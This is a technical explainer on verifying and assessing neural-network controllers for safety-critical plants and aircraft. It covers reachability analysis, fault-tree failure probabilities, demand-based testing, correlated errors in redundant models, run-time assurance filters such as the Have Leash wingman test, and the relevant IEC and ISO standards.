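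Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. The collisions are more convincing because the system fails even under these ideal conditions, but the same assumptions weaken any proof of safety. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in a proof that took about 32 minutes. But they checked for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger circle in less than half a second, so the proof would miss a pass between two checks. Established methods could cover the time between checks, but they would raise more false alarms.

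The proof also applies only to the system with rounding, so engineers relying on it must build the rounding into the real controller. Bak and Tran expect a small loss of performance and consider this acceptable in exchange for a controller that can be verified. Rober and colleagues object that rounding can change the network's behaviour, and that the method does not cover continuous outputs such as a valve position.

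Random simulation would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran ran 150 million encounters in which the vertical separation was also shrinking, and about seven ended in a collision. The system's own aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less in all of those, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

### Controllers that use a camera

Backward reachability needs an equation for what the controller receives in each state. A pressure reading is easy to describe this way, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method describes the range of real images a camera might deliver. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. In its example, an aircraft taxis along a runway, and the generator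 receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and a few numbers that stand for everything else that affects the image. The generator and controller together form one network that turns a plant state into an action, and ordinary tools can analyse it.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) made this more precise by analysing several control steps as one large network. On the taxiing problem, the older method showed that the aircraft ends up in one of 661 small cells around the centre line, and the new method narrowed this to 240.

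Their second example is a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle. They divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells and worked backwards from a collision to find the cells that are certainly safe. Simulations had already produced collisions from 3,463 of the cells.

| Steps analysed together | Cells proved safe | Cells left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 2 | 384 | 6,153 |
| 3 | 2,669 | 3,868 |

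When the analysis proceeds one control step at a time, it classifies even a car that is 60 metres from the obstacle and barely moving as possibly unsafe. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and in that time a car travelling at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres. Each cell is 60 centimetres long, so a car near the edge of one may enter the next. The analysis records only which cell the car is in, so the next step has to include the case where the car is already at the far edge. Over enough steps, the analysis includes a path on which the car reaches the obstacle.

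Reducing the controller's decisions from 20 per second to five made it easier to verify, cutting the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%. But simulations then found 4.4% more unsafe cells, so the controller was also slightly worse at braking.

The guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce, within fixed limits on its extra inputs. Cai and colleagues state that this does not guarantee safety in the real world. If the generator learned from pictures taken in dry weather, the proof does not cover a wet windscreen. The analysis can still expose faults, because if the controller causes a collision when it is given generated images, developers can test that situation with a real camera.

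### What the tools can handle in 2026

A yearly competition tests tools that analyse control loops with neural networks, mostly in the forward direction. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The table gives the time three of the tools needed for a proof.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
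|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | 4 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Drone reaching a set height | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | no proof | no proof | no proof |

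No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The proofs also start from narrow conditions and cover short periods. The proof for the car keeping its distance covers five seconds from a starting speed of 30 to 30.2 metres per second. A proof for a plant that runs for months would need a set of states that the system never leaves, as in the drum example.

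The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools could solve almost exactly the same ones. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach taking 14 minutes on the double pendulum instead of 40. Spacecraft docking has a simple plant but is still unsolved because the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance.

The two obstacle networks have the same structure, but CORA verified the robust one about 180 times faster. The robust network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. Designing a network for verification may therefore help more than waiting for better verification tools.

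A tool's result can depend on how it models the loop. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, whereas the other three assume that it holds each output until its next decision. For a single pendulum, those three proved that the network meets its specification, but immrax found a violation.

### Compared with a fault tree

Unlike a fault tree, backward reachability does not depend on an analyst to think of the causes, so nobody had to suspect the angle's scale beforehand. But engineers still have to think of what to include in the plant model. In the drum equations above, the water level changes only when water enters or leaves. They leave out swell, so a network that cuts the water supply during swell could pass the analysis.

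The number of variables is a harder limit. Dividing each variable's range into five gives 15,625 pieces for six variables and 244 million for 12. By contrast, engineers can add dozens of sensors and valves to a fault tree without much difficulty.

The output of backward reachability also needs interpretation. It consists of boxes of positions and speeds, whereas minimal cut sets list parts that a technician can test. Bak and Tran had to study individual flight paths to find out why the aircraft collided. Clustering could group similar paths, but a person would still have to explain each group.

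On a small problem, an engineer can translate the result into an event for a fault tree. Suppose the drum's level sensor reads e points too high. The network then receives x + e instead of x, and for errors of more than 2 points the exact backward step becomes:

```
x - 4 + 10 - 0.5*(x + e - 16) <= 20      so x <= 12 + e
```

As long as the level sensor reads at most 8 points too high (e ≤ 8), working backwards from the unsafe set leads only to states already in that set, so a drum that starts above 20% stays above 20%. The fault tree can therefore use the basic event "level sensor reads more than 8 points too high", whereas failure mode reasoning would give only "level sensor reads too high".

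## Giving a learned component a probability in a fault tree

An engineer can use the records of similar sensors to estimate how often a level sensor reads more than 8 points too high. If the network can also act wrongly while every sensor is accurate, the fault tree needs another basic event, such as "network gives no close command". No comparable records exist for that event.

Manufacturers measure a valve's failure rate by watching many identical valves, which age at different speeds. This method does not work for a network, because its copies behave differently only when their readings differ. A network's failure probability therefore has to describe how often the plant gets into situations that the network handles wrongly.

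The trip network with the fourth neuron gives no trip signal at 50 bar or above. Suppose the pressure jumps straight past 50 bar in one of every 1,000 demands at a refinery and in one of every 20 at a chemical works. The same network then has a PFD of 0.001 at the refinery and 0.05 at the chemical works.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, accepts that AI failures are systematic in principle but says it is more practical to treat them as random, because nobody can precisely describe the inputs that cause them. The IEC assigns no rate to systematic failures. A probability for the network is only as reliable as the engineer's knowledge of how often the inputs that cause failures occur.

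Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. For the gas pipe, the basic event might be "version 3 of the network gives no close command within two seconds of the pressure passing 98 bar, at this plant, with both sensors accurate".

### An underwater vehicle's fault tree

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) includes a neural network in a fault tree for an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables. The network recognizes objects in the vehicle's camera images. Qi and colleagues analysed the same kind of vehicle with HILLS.

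The analysis starts with a HAZOP. It applies the guide words "wrong value" to the data passed from object recognition to path planning, and lists misclassification as a cause and erratic navigation and collision among the consequences. The countermeasures include acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the network, and keeping as far away as possible when the network is uncertain.

A HAZOP row can list several causes and consequences without showing which cause leads to which consequence, so Dong and colleagues write out chains of events. One chain begins with a misclassified object, passes through three intermediate events and ends with the vehicle too close to the equipment. Each chain becomes a path in the fault tree, and gates join the paths.

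The tree can then show how reliable the network has to be. Suppose the operators accept the vehicle coming dangerously close to the equipment in one approach in 1,000. This happens only if the network misclassifies the equipment and the acoustic guidance, which has a PFD of 0.01, also fails. If the two fail independently, the network can be wrong in at most one approach in ten. Without acoustic guidance, the limit would be one in 1,000. If the network does not meet the required figure, the developers retrain it or improve another component, then repeat the calculation.

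Dong and colleagues do not set a tolerable probability for their top event. They suggest using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that such data may not exist and urge the industry to collect them.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

To estimate the network's side of the comparison, Dong and colleagues define the probability of misclassification per random input, which they describe as an extension of the PFD. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up:

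```
probability of misclassification
   =  sum over all cells of
      (share of inputs that fall in the cell)
      x (chance of a wrong answer within the cell)
```

The share is estimated by fitting a smooth curve to recorded inputs, and the chance of a wrong answer by testing many random inputs in the cell. The cells must be smaller than the distance between the two closest recorded inputs that have different correct answers, so that a single answer should be correct throughout each cell.

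Their worked example is a network that sorts points in a square into two classes, with the square divided into 62,500 cells. The error probability is 0.0030 when every cell counts equally. Weighting the cells by how often points fall in them in use raises it to 0.0049, because the network makes most of its errors near the middle, where points are most common.

However, the same network misclassified 1.8% of its test points, more than three times the weighted estimate. In another example, the test error was 8.0% and the estimate was 0.83%. If the test points reflect actual use, the test error and the estimate should measure the same thing. Part of the gap probably comes from cells that contain no recorded points. Dong and colleagues treat the network's majority answer in such a cell as correct, so a network that is wrong throughout the cell is counted as making no errors there. They acknowledge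 that this is a strong assumption if the network has regions where it performs very badly, which are the regions a safety analyst most needs to find.

The published confidence limit is also doubtful. For the first example, Dong and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.004899 and a variance of 0.000004. With that variance, their formula gives a limit of about 0.0088, so either the published limit or the variance is wrong or mislabelled.

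An image from the underwater vehicle contains almost 200,000 numbers, far too many to divide the space of possible images into cells. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the pattern of use from those, and test small regions around a random sample of images. Training the vehicle's network on deliberately altered images improved its estimated reliability. But the same training cut the recognition score of a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make the network less reliable overall.

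The vehicle's trials took place in a simulated tank, and the estimate covers only the classification of objects, not their position or the time the network takes to detect them. It is also a probability per image, whereas the fault tree needs one per approach. At ten images a second, a ten-minute inspection produces 6,000 images, and an error probability of 0.005 would mean about 30 misclassified images. One error may do no harm, but ten in a row could cause a collision, so an analyst still has to work out which runs of errors are dangerous.

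### Counting demands without a failure

A simpler approach is to test the network on complete demands and count the failures. If its true PFD is p, the chance of n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest PFD that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05      so      p ≈ 3 / n
```

This is the 95% upper limit. If one of the demands fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

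| PFD to demonstrate | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 0.0001 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A network that only just meets the target will probably fail the test. Even a network with a true PFD of 0.0005, half the target of 0.001, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a PFD of about 0.000035.

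At one real demand a year, 3,000 demands would take 3,000 years, so nearly all of them have to come from a simulator. The simulator must produce dangerous situations in the same proportions as the plant does. The demands must also be independent, so a thousand successive readings from one pressure rise count as a single demand.

Retraining invalidates the test result, and Adelard expects developers to repeat all the tests after any such change. Each repeat needs new demands, because if developers retrain on the failures and run the same 3,000 again, they are testing the network on examples it has already learned. Even with new demands, repeated attempts weaken the evidence. A network with a PFD of exactly 0.001 passes the test 5% of the time, so if developers try 14 such versions, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass.

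Engineers can deal with changed operating conditions more easily if they have kept separate results for each condition. Suppose the network has handled 3,000 gradual pressure rises and 300 sudden ones without a failure. The engineers can then say with at least 90% confidence that its PFD is below both 0.001 for gradual rises and 0.01 for sudden ones. If 1% of demands are sudden, the overall limit is 0.0011. If a new compressor raises that share to 20%, the limit becomes 0.0028, which the engineers can calculate without another test. They cannot calculate a limit this way for a condition they never tested.

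The probability is meaningless under deliberate attack, because an attacker who can alter the readings chooses what the component sees. A failure-causing input that would normally occur once in a billion demands can then occur whenever the attacker wants. Someone who tampers with the training data can also create such an input. To guard against these attacks, engineers need a worst-case method, such as a preimage calculation, and restricted access to the sensors, the data and the network.

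### Two networks that fail together

Installing two networks, either of which can close the valve, lowers the PFD much less if they often fail on the same demands. If each fails in 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of demands, so the second network reduces failures by a factor of 100. If 30% of one network's failures are also failures of the other, both fail in 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 of demands, a reduction by a factor of about three.

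Software engineers discovered this problem in programs written by people. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson ran the experiment that produced the anti-missile programs Yoon and colleagues analysed. The programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) attributes such joint failures in the classical studies to shared specifications and difficult inputs.

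Programs written by AI behave similarly. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test of 48 programs on a million inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and all but one of the others failed on fewer than 1,000 inputs. Programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

Separately trained networks also share errors, although most recent measurements are of language models answering exam questions, not controllers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares up to 349 models. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to give the same wrong answers, but so did two models with no publicly known connection. In one test, both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Engineers at a plant can program an alarm for when two networks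 disagree, but it won't go off if both make the same mistake.

More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If a designer replaces two mediocre networks with two good ones, the new pair may therefore share a larger proportion of their failures.

The overlap varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how often both models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. Across four pairs, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. These shares come from difficult science questions, so an engineer cannot use them directly as beta factors for a pressure trip.

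Adding more models does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would be right on about 98% of the questions.

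*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring the benefit of redundancy by dividing the improvement that voting delivers by the improvement expected if failures were independent. The pair of networks above fails 30 times as often as the independent calculation predicts, yet it still scores 71% on this measure.

Engineers have little guidance for estimating how often redundant learned controllers will fail together. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures for redundant networks that find objects in images, a task similar to the underwater vehicle's. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls for theoretical limits on shared errors but does not supply any. Two feedwater networks trained separately in the same simulator, where demand changes only slowly, could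 both cut the water during swell.

Engineers can avoid estimating how much the two networks' failures overlap by testing the pair as one system. If at least one network acts correctly in each of 3,000 independent demands, the pair's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, however strongly the networks' errors are correlated. But this takes as many demands as demonstrating the same PFD for a single network.

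### The Idaho framework

Nuclear engineers face a similar difficulty with ordinary software, because plants are replacing old controls with digital ones. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes and extends a set of tools that Idaho National Laboratory developed for including software failures in fault trees.

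| Tool | What engineers use it for |
|---|---|
| RESHA | Finding hazards, especially software faults that defeat several redundant channels |
| Hybrid common cause model | Estimating joint failures, much as with a beta factor |
| BAHAMAS | Estimating software failure probability when there are few or no test data |
| ORCAS | Estimating it from the defects that developers find during testing |

BAHAMAS starts from the chance that people make mistakes in each development task and the quality of the reviews meant to catch them. ORCAS links types of defect to the four types of unsafe control action from STPA. For example, about half of all timing defects lead to a command at the wrong time. Shorthill and colleagues report that a researcher had to read about 1,000 defect reports, at five to ten minutes each, to build the table of these links. Some entries are still very uncertain, and one is 0.07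 with an uncertainty of 291%.

These methods do not transfer easily to a neural network. Engineers can count mistakes in collecting and labelling its training data, but nobody writes its weights, and a reviewer cannot mark an individual weight as a defect.

For learned components, Shorthill and colleagues propose a different tool, called DARE, which compares every new input and prediction with the training data. The closer the nearest training examples are, the higher the score:

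```
score  =  accuracy on training data
          x average closeness of the N nearest training examples
```

Closeness is scored from 0 to 1. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the control system ignores the prediction and can switch to a conventional method.

DARE was tested on a network that estimates the highest temperature inside a reactor's fuel from the coolant's flow and temperature. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 10 °C. The network learned from 125 simulated losses of coolant flow. Each of the three test sets had 255 more simulated incidents of 2,000 time steps, or 510,000 predictions per set.

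| Test incidents | Wrong predictions without DARE | Predictions DARE accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 80,310 | 383,643 | 0 |
| Hotter | 108,590 | 161,077 | 0 |
| Colder | 121,195 | 209,976 | 0 |

DARE rejected every wrong prediction, but it also rejected many correct ones. In total, it rejected a quarter of the predictions in the similar incidents and well over half in the others. When Shorthill and colleagues optimized its settings on the training data to reject fewer correct predictions, it accepted about 500 wrong ones in the similar incidents.

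The incident is a better unit for the 3/n rule than the individual prediction, because the 2,000 predictions from one incident are closely related. With 255 incidents and no accepted errors, the 95% upper limit is about 1.2% of incidents, and this holds only if the simulated incidents are representative of real ones. Applying the rule to the 383,643 accepted predictions would wrongly put the error probability below 0.00001.

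Shorthill and colleagues also derive a formula that converts the DARE score into a reliability over many predictions, but they advise caution because its results can be unstable. If a network is perfect on its training data and the average closeness is 0.95, the formula gives it less than a 1% chance of making 100 predictions without a failure. The formula treats a closeness of 0.95 as a 5% chance of error, although a network can still be right about an input that is some distance from its training data. The DARE score is therefore useful for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, but the Idaho framework does not yet have a credible probability for a basic event.

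### Should engineers use such a number at all?

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They also believe that, for most AI systems, testing alone cannot provide significant assurance of safety. They advise deriving confidence from the surrounding system, for example by limiting the AI's outputs with conventional equipment.

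Adelard gives a technical reason for doubting the tests. Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as pressures just below and just above a limit, because they can predict what the program does between boundaries. But a neural network can fail far from any boundary an engineer would think to test.

This is a strong objection to choosing a few test cases by judgement. The 3/n rule, however, requires test demands in realistic proportions and a reliable way to recognize a failure, so nobody has to know where the failures are. Engineers may be able to meet both requirements for a network that receives two pressure readings and doesn't change after testing. The regulators' statement is therefore too broad if it covers every learned component, though it is fair for systems that keep learning or whose conditions of use nobody can describe.

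Even a rough limit can guide the design. Suppose a network running on the same hardware as before decides whether to close the valves on the gas pipe. Adding its upper limit to the earlier total of 0.00037 gives the following results, before any allowance for common causes.

| Failure-free demands | Limit on network's PFD | Total PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.0104 | SIL 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.0014 | SIL 2 |
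| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00047 | SIL 3 |

After 3,000 demands, the network accounts for about 73% of the total and the pair of valves for 12%, so better valves would hardly help. After 30,000, the valves and the logic solver's hardware each contribute more than the network, and further testing would help little. The comparison tends to overstate the network's share, because its figure is an upper limit while the others are averages.

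Meeting a band in the table is not enough to claim a SIL, because a failure-free test does not show how the designers controlled systematic failures.

Networks that interpret images are much harder to test this way because, Adelard expects, people would have to judge most of the test cases. At two minutes each, judging 30,000 cases would take 1,000 hours. The judges would also have to be more reliable than the network, since someone who misses one in every few failures cannot confirm that there were none.

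## Keeping the safety function outside the network

Engineers who cannot find a credible failure probability for a network can leave it unanalysed and protect the plant with a conventional safety instrumented system (SIS). The network runs the process, and the SIS, which has its own sensors, function block program and valve, shuts the process down when a hazard appears. Fault trees and failure mode reasoning apply to the SIS as they would without a network. The network can still cause accidents if it interferes with the SIS, if it creates hazards faster than the SIS can respond, or if it creates them so often that the SIS's rare failures add up.

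### Separating protection from control

IEC 61511 calls the plant's ordinary control system the basic process control system. This system must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS, unless designers build it to the standard's own rules (IEC, 2003). Where safety functions share equipment with other functions, the standard requires that neither a failure of the other functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure. The condition on programming access matters for a learned controller because its developers may retrain it every few months, and an engineer who uploads new weights must not be able to change the pressure limit in the SIS by mistake.

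The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, says that buying the two systems from different suppliers, with different design teams, gives some assurance against common-cause failures. If both systems come from one supplier, the same people may design, change and maintain them, so the Association calls for separate teams, documents and procedures. This is good advice for learned controllers too. If one engineer forgets swell both when building the training simulator and when writing the trip program, the network may cut the water supply at the wrong moment and the SIS may respond too late.

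Even a fully independent SIS can be too slow. Suppose the gas pipe can withstand 110 bar, the SIS reacts at 98 bar, and its valve takes four seconds to close. The SIS protects the pipe as long as the pressure rises less than 3 bar per second. If a network opens the supply valve abruptly and the pressure rises 5 bar per second, it reaches 118 bar before the shut-off valve closes, although every part of the SIS works. Engineers can prevent this with a conventional limit on how fast the network may move the supply valve.

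### Credit for the control system

Companies also build protective actions into the control system. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who helps write the standard, gives the example of a heater in which liquid flows through tubes inside a firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The SIS can shut off the fuel, but restarting the heater takes a long time and may disrupt the rest of the plant. Many companies therefore program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum when the flow drops. They also delay the full shutdown, because the tubes usually take many minutes or longer to fail.

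IEC limits how much such an action may count in the risk calculation. In the first edition of the standard, the risk reduction factor claimed for an ordinary control system had to be below 10, and designers who claimed more had to build the system to the standard's requirements. Marszal quotes the limit in the current edition as "less than or equal to 10". An engineer must therefore assume that the control system fails on at least one demand in ten, even if its network turned down the flame correctly in 10,000 simulated losses of flow.

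According to Marszal, the current edition also allows at most two items in the same accident sequence to depend on the control system, including the failure that started it. Engineers may therefore count two protective actions in that system if the sequence started with a broken pump, for example, but only one if it started with a control failure. The actions need separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices. Marszal's fault trees show that two actions sharing only the central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000.

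A standby computer does not count as an independent layer, because it takes over only when diagnostics detect a failure in the main computer. The diagnostics may not detect a failure when a network commands too little flow.

### How often the network creates a demand

As long as demands are rare, the accident frequency is a simple product:

```
accidents per year  =  demands per year  x  PFD of the SIS
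```

Suppose the old controller caused one demand in ten years and the network that replaces it causes one a year.

| Controller | Demands per year | PFD of the SIS | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Network | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Network with a better SIS | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The SIS is the same in the first two rows, but accidents are ten times as frequent with the network. To return to the old accident rate, the company needs an SIS that is ten times as reliable, which usually means a higher SIL.

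A network can raise the demand rate without any obvious fault. If its reward depends on production, and production is highest just below the pressure limit, training may lead it to run the plant closer to the limit than an operator would. Ordinary disturbances then push the pressure over the limit more often.

If demands are frequent, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD overstates the danger from random failures. An accident reveals the hidden fault in the SIS, so each fault can cause only one accident before staff repair it. With annual tests, a PFD of 0.001 corresponds to about 0.002 dangerous failures a year. Even if the network caused a demand every week, random failures would lead to at most about one accident in 500 years, whereas the multiplication gives one in 19. But a systematic fault, such as a limit set too high, can make the SIS fail on the first demand.

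Engineers can count demands on the safety function, but accidents are usually too rare to count. If a plant runs the network for three years without a demand, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the network causes fewer than one a year, provided that operating conditions stay the same. Showing that it causes fewer than one every ten years would take 30 years without a demand, or three years at each of ten similar plants. If engineers retrain the network, they have to start the count again.

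Better evidence than that would not justify more credit for the control system, because IEC's limit of about one dangerous failure in 11 years still applies. If the owner relies on a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable, HSE treats the system as safety-related.

### Run-time assurance

A safety instrumented system (SIS) usually stops the process, but engineers can also add a system that corrects the network's commands and lets the process continue. This approach, called run-time assurance, uses a monitor, a simple backup controller and a rule for switching to the backup.

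In the drum example used for backward reachability, steam removes 4% of the drum's capacity between decisions, and the network adds between 0 and 10%. Suppose the level must stay at 21% or above. Before a command u reaches the valve, the monitor calculates the next level, x − 4 + u, where x is the current level. If the result is below 21%, the backup controller opens the valve fully, which raises the level by 6 points. At 25% or above, the monitor never intervenes, because even a closed valve leaves the drum at least 21% full. The proof uses only the plant equation and the valve's range, so the network can be any size. A real monitor would also need an upper limit to keep the drum from overfilling.

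*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* distinguishes three designs. A filter makes small changes to unsafe commands. A switching system carries out a prepared safety manoeuvre and then returns control to the network. A latched system keeps the backup in charge for longer, until specified conditions are met. Process engineers already use similar designs. A conventional trip is latched, because IEC standards normally require the SIS to hold the safe state until someone resets it. An interlock, which blocks a dangerous command and then resets itself, is closer to a filter.

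The filter in the paper solves a small optimization problem at every step:

```
choose the command u closest to the network's command
such that   (rate of change of h)  +  alpha(h)  >=  0
```

Here h is the remaining safety margin, such as the drum level minus 21. The function alpha is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the margin may shrink quickly when it is large but not at all once it reaches zero. Suppose the drum's filter lets the margin shrink by at most a quarter per decision. The table compares the least water the filter allows with the least needed to keep the level from falling below 21% after the next decision.

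| Drum level | Least water to stay at 21% | Least water with the gradual filter |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 29% | 0 | 2% |
| 25% | 0 | 3% |
| 23% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 21% | 4% | 4% |

The gradual filter starts to restrict the network below 37%, while the other rule restricts it only below 25%. But that rule has no allowance for anything missing from the plant equation. If the valve responds one decision late, for example, the rule has to start at 29%.

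A monitor must also act before recovery becomes impossible. In the paper's example, an aircraft is still at the minimum permitted distance from another but is approaching too fast to avoid a collision. A monitor that checked only the distance would classify this state as safe. Errors in the plant model, such as the missing swell in the drum equation, can have the same effect.

### The analysis of a neural wingman

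The paper applies STPA to a planned flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with another flown by a human pilot. A filter corrects any command that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of the permitted airspace. A monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board the wingman if the aircraft exceeds its limits on, for example, speed or angle of attack. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

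The analysis starts from five kinds of loss, including injury, damage to the aircraft and failure of the mission, and six hazards. It then examines the signals between the components. These are typical entries:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Network gives a command that would bring the aircraft too close | Training ignored the safety limits | Penalize violations in training, or train with the filter switched on |
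| Filter gives an unsafe command | Faulty position report | Check reports against earlier ones and the aircraft's limits; alert the pilot |
| Filter gives an unsafe command | Filter and receiving component use different units | Use the units and format the receiver expects |
| Filter gives a command too late | Calculation takes too long | Finish within part of each time step |
| Filter gives no safe command | Crew switched it back on when the aircraft were already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
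| Pilot takes over too early | Pilot does not know the automatic limits well | Explain the limits before every test |

The appendix lists five requirements for the network's output and 16 for the filter's. Engineers therefore still have plenty to analyse when the safety function is kept outside the network, but most of it concerns a filter whose design they can read and check. The work also changed the design, because it showed that the crew needed more feedback from the components and that the system had to check the starting position before each test.

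If the filter is on during training and prevents every near miss, the network may never learn to keep its distance, and the filter would then have to correct it more often in flight. A higher demand rate makes the filter's own failures more dangerous, just as it does for an SIS. The planned tests include some networks trained with the filter and others trained without it.

The filter has no information about the turbulent air behind the leading aircraft, so the safety pilot has to watch for that. The paper also leaves designers to decide how often the filter may miss a dangerous command or change a safe one. It analyses a test that had not yet taken place, so it has no flight data on how well the filter works.

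### What the standards say about AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment protected by conventional safety functions, and in the design and development of safety functions. The arrangement described so far is the second. The report discusses how to detect when a system should switch away from AI and how to keep its behaviour within safe limits. Its guidance is not binding.

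A planned series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is meant to set requirements for the same three uses. The British standards body BSI says the reason for the project is that existing general safety standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's German project page for Part 1, engineers are meant to use the new requirements together with existing functional safety standards. The series was still in preparation in 2026, and Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April.

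IEC 61508 is the general standard behind IEC 61511. Its second edition, from 2010, is still in force and barely covers AI. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and does not recommend this use for SIL 2 or above. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition ended on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition refers to three classes of software technology from TR 5469. Broadly, existing functional safety standards are sufficient for class I, additional methods are needed and available for class II, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. The draft of Part 1 that BSI published for comment applies to class I, and to class II in combination with TS 22440. For class III, it states only that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software. The draft of Part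 3, on software, is less clear, because it lists all three classes without explaining how their requirements differ.

IEC's summary of the new Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), describes the change on AI as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. Companies that want AI inside a safety function will therefore depend heavily on TS 22440. A company that keeps its network outside the SIS can use the existing standards for the SIS, but its hazard analysis must still include the demands the network causes.

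### Where separation is difficult

Some processes cannot just stop. An aircraft's backup controller must keep flying the aircraft until it lands, so its failure rate per hour matters as much as its chance of starting correctly. It can still be much simpler than the network, because it only has to keep the aircraft stable and away from other aircraft. Have Leash can rely on a pilot for this, but an unmanned aircraft cannot.

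A hazard may also be hard to detect without another learned component. In Have Leash, the leading aircraft transmits its position, so the filter does not have to recognize it in a camera image. Other aircraft may not transmit their position or have radio contact with the test crew. If one comes close, the safety pilot is supposed to take control. In a factory, engineers can often put a light barrier around a robot instead of teaching a network to recognize people. The robot will stop more often than necessary, but the barrier has a measurable failure rate. A public road has no such barrier, so a car's monitor may need its own network to detect pedestrians. That puts a learned component inside the safety function, and the monitor may miss the same pedestrians as the controller.

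Shared sensors are a more common weakness. Suppose the controller and the SIS use the same pressure sensor, which sticks at a normal reading 50 times per billion hours, or 0.00044 times a year. If every such failure hides a dangerous pressure from both systems and causes an accident, the total in the first row of the demand table rises from 0.0001 to 0.00054 accidents a year. Giving the SIS its own sensor removes most of this increase.

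Have Leash has the same weakness. The paper describes run-time assurance as completely independent of the main controller, but the network, the filter and the second monitor all receive the same position data. Only the safety pilot and the test engineer on board can check the instruments independently, against what they see through the window. An operational version without a crew would need another source of position data, such as a separate radar.

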